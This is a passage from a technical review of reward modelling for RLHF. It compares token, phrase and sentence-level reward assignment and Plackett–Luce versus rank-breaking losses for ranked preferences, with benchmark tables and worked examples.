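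Averaged over three versions of ROUGE, token rewards scored 32.63 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 31.69 for one reward per summary. On XSum the scores were 23.71 and 22.55. Yang and colleagues conclude that their method's gain comes mainly from token rewards. The XSum results fit that conclusion, but on CNN/DailyMail supervised training alone averaged 29.23, so one reward per summary already gave most of the improvement. The choice of aggregation function mattered about as much as having token rewards at all. With the soft maximum, token rewards averaged 31.77 on CNN/DailyMail, hardly better than one reward per summary.

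The comparison also changes two things at once. In the token version, the weights on the tokens of each reference summary add up to 1, but the researchers removed this normalisation for the summary-level version. As written, the formula then gives an 80-token reference twice the total weight of a 40-token reference with the same reward. A cleaner control would have kept the normalisation and weighted all the tokens in a reference equally. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from distinguishing between tokens.

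Twenty people rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5. Summaries from the token-reward version of T5-base averaged 3.61, compared with 3.29 for the best reinforcement-learning baseline, 2.92 for supervised training and 3.88 for the reference summaries. The evaluators didn't rate a version trained with one reward per summary, so these ratings are better evidence for the method as a whole than for its token rewards.

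The task of writing prompts for text classification can't test the effect of length, because every prompt in the main experiment had 5 tokens. The soft maximum was more accurate than the average on news topics (83.3% against 82.8%) and less accurate on one set of film reviews (91.2% against 92.6%). Both differences are smaller than the variation between prompts.

A follow-up with longer prompts is more informative about training speed. RLPrompt, an earlier method that gives one reward at the end, scored 90.5% on the film reviews with 5 tokens, 75.8% with 10 and 65.2% with 20. Token rewards with the average scored 92.6%, 86.0% and 80.9%. We would expect this growing gap if a single delayed reward becomes harder to learn from as the text gets longer. However, the researchers used default settings for both methods and acknowledge that RLPrompt might need careful tuning on longer prompts. The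 token rewards also didn't prevent padding, as the longer prompts mostly contained many repeated tokens, such as "Movie".

### Phrase rewards in larger models

Yin and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using data that included human preferences and training with PPO on open-ended questions. They compared a reward for each phrase, a reward for each token, and one reward for the whole response. The table shows their results for a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the advantage of longer responses. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user queries, and MT-Bench rates conversations on 80 tasks. Language models judged the responses on all three benchmarks.

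| Reward for | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted (%) | Characters per response | Arena-Hard (%) | Tokens per response | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.31 | 9.50 | 1,221 | 10.4 | 469 | 6.82 |
| Whole response | 21.20 | 20.99 | 2,218 | 18.7 | 513 | 7.11 |
| Token | 23.84 | 20.87 | 1,744 | 26.0 | 622 | 7.13 |
| Phrase | 25.11 | 28.57 | 2,264 | 30.4 | 616 | 7.15 |

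The character counts are for AlpacaEval and the token counts are for Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, phrase rewards gave responses of nearly the same length as whole-response rewards, so length can't explain the unadjusted gain of 7.6 points. On Arena-Hard, phrase rewards gave responses 20% longer than whole-response rewards did, which may account for part of the 11.7-point gain. Token rewards matched the unadjusted AlpacaEval score of whole-response rewards with responses 21% shorter.

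The evidence that phrases work better than tokens is weaker. Yin and colleagues give no error bars, and with 805 prompts, chance could easily produce a difference of 1.3 points on the length-controlled measure. The MT-Bench differences are too small to mean much.

Phrase rewards also scored highest on all three benchmarks with two models of 3.8 billion parameters. Token rewards are finer-grained but helped less consistently. They beat whole-response rewards on all three benchmarks with one model, but with Phi3-mini they were slightly ahead on length-controlled AlpacaEval (27.8% against 27.1%) and behind on Arena-Hard (27.2% against 31.3%).

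GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is scored against known answers rather than by a judge's taste. Phi3-mini scored 81.6% on it before training, 77.8% after training with whole-response rewards, 86.7% with phrase rewards and 87.3% with token rewards.

*What "token" means in the 2025 update.* In January 2025, Yang and colleagues added results from this follow-up to their original paper. For Llama-3.1 Instruct with 8 billion parameters, "token" rewards score 45.81% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 49.3% on Arena-Hard and 7.93 on MT-Bench, compared with 40.77%, 36.6% and 7.76 for whole-response rewards. The update doesn't define "token", but the label probably refers to per-token rewards rather than the new phrase method, because the "token" row for Llama-3 in the same table exactly matches the per-token results above (23.84, 26.0 and 7.13). If so, the 45.81% score is evidence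 for token rewards but doesn't show whether phrases do better.

### Better judgement or better training

Phrase rewards could help because the reward model judges responses more accurately, or because the policy learns more from rewards given throughout a response. Yin and colleagues ran two hybrid experiments on Phi3-mini that help separate these explanations.

In one experiment, the reward model was trained on phrases, but the policy received only the average phrase reward, as a single number for the whole response. The policy scored 27.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 30.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.1% and 31.3% with an ordinary whole-response reward model. When the policy received a separate reward for each phrase, it scored 31.1% and 34.0%. The phrase model was apparently no better at judging complete responses, and the policy benefited only when it received the separate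 rewards.

The other experiment used an ordinary whole-response reward model to reward each phrase. Training with these rewards lowered the length-controlled score from 18.9% to 14.4%, and the average response shrank to 691 characters. So frequent rewards aren't enough by themselves, and the reward model has to learn rewards for phrases.

Results also depend heavily on how the rewards are applied to the policy. Without the correction for a phrase's position, a policy trained on phrase rewards scored only 19.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, well below one trained on whole-response rewards. The correction added 11 points, which put the complete phrase method 4 points above whole-response rewards. Placing each phrase's reward on one token instead of splitting it evenly raised the Arena-Hard score from 34.0% to 39.1%, but lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 31.1% to 26.0%.

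None of these experiments directly tests whether the right phrases got the credit. The closest evidence is a pair of examples that compare phrase and token rewards on the same text. In a description of Buddhism, the token model gave high rewards to isolated pieces of words such as "meditation", while the phrase model favoured complete key phrases. In the repetitive answer about earthquakes mentioned earlier, the token model gave high rewards to some of the repeated tokens, but the phrase model did not. These examples illustrate how token rewards can go wrong, but two texts are too few to estimate how often they do.

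### Scoring unfinished text

A related problem appears in *reward-guided generation*, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses a reward model to help choose each token. For each of the most likely next tokens, the program combines the language model's log-probability with the reward model's score for the text so far plus that token. This requires scores for unfinished responses, but some earlier methods used reward models trained only on finished ones.

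Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on comparisons of whole responses may give an unfinished response any score. In the extreme case, it scores every unfinished response at zero and gives the real score only to the complete one. This fits the comparisons perfectly but gives the generator no guidance until the last token. The theorem only establishes what training permits, and a real network may well do better. However, the failed hybrid experiment with whole-response rewards on phrases suggests that the problem also occurs in practice.

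Their remedy is to train on unfinished responses too. For every length $i$, they cut both responses to their first $i$ tokens and treat the beginning of the preferred response as preferred. (When one response is shorter, they pad it to match the other.) With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores then satisfy

$$\sigma\big(r(y_1^{1:i})-r(y_2^{1:i})\big)=P\big(y_1\succ y_2\mid y_1^{1:i},\,y_2^{1:i}\big)$$

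where $y^{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of a response. The score of an unfinished response becomes a forecast of how its completed version will fare. If answers that begin with "Canberra" beat answers that begin with "It" 80% of the time, the first word alone produces a score gap of $\ln 4\approx1.39$.

Rashid and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier guidance methods and performed about as well as PPO and DPO, without fine-tuning the language model. They also prove that their generator doesn't exactly reproduce the policy that reinforcement learning on complete responses aims for.

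This independently supports the view that a model needs training on parts of a response before it can score them. But a token can raise the forecast without making the response better. For example, if the people who wrote the best answers in a dataset also tend to open with "Great question", an accurate forecast would rise after those words, even if readers would have liked the answers just as much without them. A method that rewards each token by the change in the forecast would then teach the policy to write the phrase.

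### Dividing a score among sentences

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that finer rewards are better. People usually judge whether a claim is correct or an instruction has been followed, and these judgments involve whole sentences. If the labels are noisy and apply only to complete responses, dividing them too finely can amplify the noise and make training unstable.

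Their method keeps an ordinary whole-response reward model and divides its score in two stages. A program first replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the score and a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning change. Regression turns these records into an influence vector $v_i$ for each sentence. A formula borrowed from bargaining theory then converts the vectors into positive utilities $u_i$, and each sentence receives the share

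$$r_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R(x,y)$$

If the response scores 2.0 and its three sentences have utilities of 3, 1 and 1, the sentences receive rewards of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. In the second stage, a small network divides each sentence's reward among its tokens, again in positive proportions. The total always equals the original score, so splitting a response into more sentences or tokens doesn't add reward.

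Chen and colleagues report more stable training across several datasets and competitive results on preference benchmarks, but their formulas don't always assign blame correctly. Because the shares are positive, every sentence in a response with a positive score gets a positive reward, even a false one. If the influence vectors of different sentences are unrelated, the formula reduces to $u_i=\lVert v_i\rVert$, which measures how strongly a sentence affects the score but not whether it raises or lowers it. An error that lowers the score by 1 could then get as large a reward as a fact that raises it by 1. This matters less for Chen and colleagues' goal, since they put stability ahead of precise credit.

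Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, also favour a unit between the token and the whole response. They argue that token-level estimates are inaccurate because the network that produces them is hard to train, and that a single signal for a whole response is too coarse. They studied reasoning tasks rather than preferences, so their work supports the choice of unit more than it supports learning rewards from comparisons.

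Two studies learn token or phrase rewards from whole-sequence labels and compare them with whole-sequence rewards, but these studies share two authors. Other groups have tested different methods, so there is little independent evidence on this comparison.

### How to test whether the credit is correct

In the most direct test, readers would choose between two responses and then mark the passages that helped and those that hurt. A researcher could then compare pairs of tokens, one from each kind of passage, and count how often the token from the helpful passage has the higher learned reward. Random rewards would be right half the time, and agreement between readers would give a rough upper limit on accuracy. *Fine-Grained RLHF* already trains language models on human feedback about passages, with separate reward models for qualities such as factuality and relevance. The same kind of data could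 test rewards learned only from whole-response comparisons.

Readers don't always know why they preferred a response, so a second test would be to edit the text and see how the rewards change. Suppose that correcting one false sentence raises a response's win rate against a fixed alternative from 30% to 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its score should rise by $\ln(0.6/0.4)-\ln(0.3/0.7)\approx1.25$. A reward function that assigns credit correctly should show most of this increase in the corrected sentence. If the increase appears mainly at the end token, the total reward is correct but assigned to the wrong token.

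Two further controls would measure how much correct credit matters for training. The first is to shuffle the phrase rewards within each response before giving them to the policy, which keeps their total but no longer matches each reward to its phrase. If the policy learned just as well, the benefit must have come from something other than accurate credit. The second is to train the policy with one reward per response for much longer. Yin and colleagues trained their Llama-3 policies for a single pass through the prompts, so their results don't show whether the policy with one reward per response would eventually catch up.

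## Learning from rankings of three or more outputs

A person who compares two answers to a prompt can often read a few more and rank them all. A ranking of four answers gives the order of six pairs, so ranking is a way to collect more labels with little extra effort. A developer can model the ranking as one event, or split it into pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair. The two approaches are identical for two outputs, but for three or more they rest on different assumptions about the judge.

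Both need only one score for each output, so either works with any of the scoring methods described earlier.

### Choosing the best remaining output

The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of the $K$ outputs, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each choice, an output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If we number the outputs from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is the product of these choices:

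$$P(1\succ2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose outputs A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The judge picks A first with probability $7.39/11.11\approx0.665$, and then B over C with probability $2.72/3.72\approx0.731$. Only C remains, so the last factor is 1. The correct order therefore has a probability of $0.665\times0.731\approx0.49$.

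With two outputs, only the first factor matters. It equals $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$, which is the Bradley–Terry probability.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}-s_k\Big)$$

Learning-to-rank researchers introduced this loss in 2008 as ListMLE. Yang and colleagues extend it to texts of different lengths by using an aggregation function to compute each text's score from its token rewards.

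The model's main assumption is that the odds of picking one output over another don't depend on the other candidates. When both A and B remain, the judge is $e^{s_A-s_B}$ times as likely to pick A as B, however good or bad the others are.

### Splitting the ranking into pairs

*Rank breaking* replaces a ranking with the pairwise comparisons it implies. The ranking A, B, C becomes three labels: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Training then adds up or averages their Bradley–Terry losses, as if a judge had made each comparison separately. (T-REX also turns ranked demonstrations into pairs, and then cuts clips from them.)

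In the example, the three labels have probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, and their product is about 0.47. This is close to the Plackett–Luce value of 0.49, but it isn't the probability of a ranking. The table shows what each method gives for every possible outcome.

| Outcome | Plackett–Luce | Product of the three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
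| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Cycles | 0 | 0.127 |

Three independent comparisons can form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The two possible cycles have a combined probability of about 0.13, but a judge who ranks the outputs can never produce one.

Rank breaking's only error is treating the pairs as independent. It still gives sensible scores because it uses the correct probability for each pair taken alone. For example, the Plackett–Luce probabilities of the three rankings that put A ahead of B add up to $0.486+0.179+0.066=0.731$, exactly the Bradley–Terry value.

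This holds if the developer uses all the pairs or a random selection of them. Keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking to save computation biases the scores. A is ahead in only about 70% of the rankings where A and B are next to each other, so the learned gap between them would be too small.

### Why InstructGPT kept the pairs together

The best-known use of rank breaking is in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

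At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response appeared in as many as eight pairs and so could affect eight separate updates. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

where lower numbers again mean better responses. The reward model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. Training also became much cheaper, since the network had to process each response only once instead of once for every pair that included it.

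Averaging also prevents prompts with more responses from dominating the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would have six times as many terms as a prompt with four.

Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these are much less informative than 36 separate judgements. We can estimate the difference from the Plackett–Luce model using Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a parameter. If the responses are equally good, a ranking of nine is about as informative as 12 independent comparisons of random pairs, and a ranking of four, which yields 6 pairs, is about as informative as 4. Ranking can still save a judge time.

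### How much the full ranking model gains

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare the two approaches mathematically. They assume that judges follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. One estimator maximises the probability of the full rankings, and the other uses rank breaking as InstructGPT does. They prove that both converge to the true weights. With $n$ rankings, the error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

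$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$. The error here counts only differences in the weights that would change how the responses in the data compare.

The full ranking model has the smaller variance when there are many rankings because it correctly accounts for the connections between pairs, which rank breaking ignores. Zhu and colleagues therefore call it more efficient, but this result depends on judges ranking outputs as the model assumes.

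The advantage is small for short rankings. If the outputs in each ranking are equally good, the model's formulas imply that rank breaking needs about 4% more rankings to reach the same precision when each ranking has three outputs, 6% more with four, 9% more with five and 14% more with nine. For very long rankings, the figure approaches a third.

A more precise reward function doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response has an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because a response the data hardly cover can get a high score by chance. Their *pessimistic* method lowers the scores of such responses. Both estimators then lead to near-optimal policies under the paper's assumptions, so covering the right responses may matter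 more than how the developer treats the rankings.

### Judges who don't follow the model

Real judges may be unable to rank every output. Yu and colleagues note that rankings carry more information than pairs but are harder for annotators to produce. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If that rate applies to the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine outputs, a second contractor would reverse about 10 of them.

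Ties are easy to handle with rank breaking, because a developer can drop the tied pair or label it $\mu=\tfrac12$ without changing the other pairs. The Plackett–Luce model assigns no probability to ties, so a developer using it has to extend the model or choose an order arbitrarily.

Rank breaking has an advantage for only some partial rankings. If a judge names the best two of nine responses in order and leaves the rest unranked, the Plackett–Luce calculation can stop after two choices. But if the judge names only the worst response, the calculation has to account for all 40,320 possible orders of the other eight. Rank breaking would use only the eight pairs that include the worst response, but selecting these pairs introduces a slight bias, as does keeping only neighbouring pairs.

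Carelessness at the bottom of a ranking is a bigger problem for the full Plackett–Luce model than for rank breaking. If a new reward function gives nine responses the same score, one Plackett–Luce update pushes the top response up with a strength of 0.89 and the bottom response down with a strength of 1.83, because the bottom response lost all eight choices, including the last ones, when it had few competitors. Rank breaking pushes the two responses equally hard. If a tired judge picks the best few answers carefully and orders the rest at random, the full model gives more influence to the random part. A developer who knows where the careful part ends can again stop the calculation there.

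Near-duplicates also cause problems, and a language model that answers the same prompt several times may well produce them. Suppose B and B′ are almost identical, and the judge is indifferent between them and A. The judge then ranks B and B′ next to each other, with A first in half the rankings and last in the other half. Rank breaking correctly gives A a 50% chance of beating B. The best Plackett–Luce fit gives A a 44% chance, because last places lower its score more than first places raise it.

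The Plackett–Luce model also assumes that the judge ranks from the top down, picking the best remaining output each time. If the judge instead removed the worst output first, using the same kind of formula with the signs of the scores reversed, the order A, C, B in the earlier example would have a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.18. A model that multiplies the probabilities of the pairwise comparisons gives the same result in either direction.

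So the full model makes better use of rankings from a judge who orders every output carefully, while rank breaking is safer when the rankings contain ties, duplicates or guesses. Theory alone can't settle the choice between them. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh found rank breaking could perform better than the full model on the same rankings, with less computation. Xu and Kankanhalli, by contrast, proved that the full model is less sensitive to small changes when preferences are nearly certain.

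### When the outputs have different lengths

If scores are sums of positive token rewards, one long output can distort learning for the whole group. Suppose a judge ranks three answers of 4, 4 and 20 tokens and puts the longest last. An untrained reward function that gives every token 0.5 scores them 2, 2 and 10.

The model gives the long answer a probability of nearly 1 in both of the choices that affect the loss. Plackett–Luce training therefore pushes the long answer's score down with a strength of 2.00 and pushes each short answer's score up with a strength of 1.00. The two upward pushes differ by only 0.0003, so the reward function learns almost nothing about which short answer the judge preferred. Training would have to correct the effect of length before it could separate the short answers.

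Rank breaking keeps the comparison between the two short answers separate. Before averaging, it pushes the better short answer up by 1.50, the other short answer up by 0.50 and the long answer down by 2.00, so the two short answers start to move apart immediately.

Rankings also provide information about $c$, the constant added to every step's reward. When scores are sums, the derivative of the Plackett–Luce loss with respect to $c$ is

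$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial c}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\bar n_k-n_k\big)$$

where $n_k$ is the length of the $k$-th output in the ranking, and $\bar n_k$ is the length that the model expects the judge to choose at that point. Training therefore raises $c$ when the judge picks longer outputs than the model expected. With an average, the constant cancels, just as it does for pairs.

With the average that Yang and colleagues use, adding a text to the group can change one existing text's chance of beating another, because the factor $C$ depends on the length of every text. In the earlier example, where texts A and B had 4 and 10 tokens, $C$ was 7 and A had a 94% chance of beating B. If we add a third text with 40 tokens, $C$ rises to 18, the scores of A and B become 16.2 and 9.0, and A's chance of beating B rises to 99.9%.

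This conflicts with the assumption that the odds between two outputs don't depend on the other outputs in the group, although each group still gets valid probabilities. Using one value of $C$ for the whole dataset would avoid the problem and keep the scores at a similar size.

### How many texts to rank

Yang and colleagues tested how the number of texts in each ranking affects their method. They trained summarisation models with the average and groups of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 texts. The table gives the mean of three ROUGE scores.

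| Texts in each ranking | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.52 | 23.64 |
| 3 | 32.63 | 23.71 |
| 5 | 32.56 | 23.65 |
| 7 | 32.56 | 23.70 |
| 9 | 32.64 | 23.73 |

They conclude that three or more texts are generally better than two. Every larger group scored higher than groups of two, but by at most 0.12 points, and the scores don't rise steadily with group size. Each figure comes from three training runs, and many of the individual ROUGE scores varied between runs by nearly as much as these differences. The choice of aggregation function mattered more than group size in their experiments.

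The test also favoured longer rankings in two ways. An automatic metric, Meteor, ranked the texts, so the rankings avoided the mistakes a tired human judge might make near the bottom. Larger groups also gave the reward function more texts to learn from at each step. A fairer test of rankings against pairs would hold the number of texts or the judge's time constant. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare the Plackett–Luce loss with rank breaking, so their results don't show which is better for texts of different lengths.

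### Rankings of images for robot control

Katkuri and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, though with images. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images of the scene at a time by progress on the task. Longer rankings take people more effort, but this matters less for a model, which can rank several images in one request and does not tire.

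For each group size, they trained one reward function with the Plackett–Luce loss and another with rank breaking. Both methods used four ranking requests in each of 182 training rounds. Another baseline used the same number of requests but compared only two images at a time. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over five training runs.

| Method | Images per request | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
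|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rank breaking | 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Plackett–Luce | 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rank breaking | 4 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Plackett–Luce | 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rank breaking | 5 | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Separate pairs | 2 | 89 | 39 | 38 |

Rank breaking had the higher average in six of the nine matched comparisons. The largest difference was for pressing the button with five images, where Plackett–Luce averaged 26% and rank breaking 7%. The p-value for this difference was 0.045, or 0.405 after correcting for multiple comparisons. None of the other differences was significant even before the correction.

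Katkuri and colleagues describe the button result as evidence that keeping the full ranking can help, but they advise caution. I give the result little weight. The standard errors in the table range from 3 to 22 percentage points, so five runs can't detect an advantage as small as theory predicts for such short rankings. Katkuri and colleagues also emphasise that at least one of the three Plackett–Luce group sizes was competitive with the other methods on every task, but choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results makes any method look better.

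Longer rankings didn't clearly work better than pairs. Comparing two images at a time worked as well as any ranking method on the drawer task and reasonably well on the button task, although each request gave less information. When the researchers cut the feedback to one ranking of three images per round on the drawer task, success fell to 49% with Plackett–Luce and 55% with rank breaking, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%.

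The reward function scored single images, so nothing in this experiment varied in length. The results are evidence about how to use rankings, but not about how to combine step rewards in outputs of different lengths.

### What a ranking reveals about margins

Rankings, like pairwise comparisons, record only the order of outputs, not how much better one is than another. If a judge ranks A above B and B above C, the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B or the gap between B and C. But we can't tell from the ranking whether A is far better than B or only slightly better.

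A fitted model estimates the size of the gap between two outputs' rewards from how consistently judges prefer one to the other. If A beats B in 73% of rankings, the estimated gap under the Plackett–Luce model is 1. This assumes that judges make random errors of a certain kind and that these errors are equally large everywhere. If one group of judges picks the better answer 90% of the time and a more distracted group picks it 60% of the time, the estimated gaps are 2.2 and 0.4, even if both groups agree on how much better that answer is.

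A single ranking can't determine how far apart the scores should be. Doubling the scores in the first example from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of the observed order from 0.49 to 0.76, and multiplying them by larger factors brings it as close to 1 as we like. Only conflicting rankings, or limits on what the network can fit, stop the gaps from growing.

Rankings, like pairwise comparisons, don't show how good the outputs are in absolute terms. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probability of a ranking, so four terrible answers can produce the same ranking as four excellent ones. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

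### Ranking comparisons by strength

To learn about margins, a developer can collect evidence about how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such evidence to rank comparisons instead of outputs, again with the Plackett–Luce model. For example, a comparison that the judge made quickly might rank above one that took longer, because people often decide faster when their preference is strong.

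The score of each comparison is the difference $s_w-s_l$ between the preferred and rejected outputs. The method adds an imaginary item with a fixed score of zero at the bottom of every ranking. Training therefore pushes each difference above zero, which reproduces the judge's preference, and makes the differences larger for stronger preferences. With only one comparison, the probability is

$$\frac{e^{s_w-s_l}}{e^{s_w-s_l}+e^0}=\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

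so the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose a reward function gives a difference of 2 to a strong preference and 1 to a weak one. Adding the zero item gives the scores from the first example, so the correct order has a probability of 0.49. If the two differences were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.22. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training can't distinguish these cases, because the product of the two preference probabilities is 0.64 in both.

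The method needs only the order of the preference strengths, and it can restrict rankings to comparisons made under similar conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues rank response times separately for each annotator because some people read more slowly than others. In their text experiment, they also used eight length groups, presumably because longer responses take longer to read. Without such grouping, the reward function could be trained as if the extra time needed to read a long answer showed a weak preference.

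Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged every pair of responses. Agreement among the four was the most useful signal of preference strength. Using it raised the RewardBench 2 benchmark score by an average of 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry across 30 training runs, and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Response times didn't help. The researchers suggest that this was because annotators also had to rate and explain their choices, which added time unrelated to the strength of their preference.

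A control with random strengths also beat Bradley–Terry on held-out MultiPref comparisons when both trained for three passes through the data, so some of the improvement there came from the ranking loss itself, which seems to reduce overfitting. The control didn't improve the RewardBench 2 score, so the gain on that benchmark is better evidence that information about strength helps.

Measuring agreement also takes more labeling, since several people must judge the same pair. The method currently discards ties, although a tie is good evidence that the margin is small.
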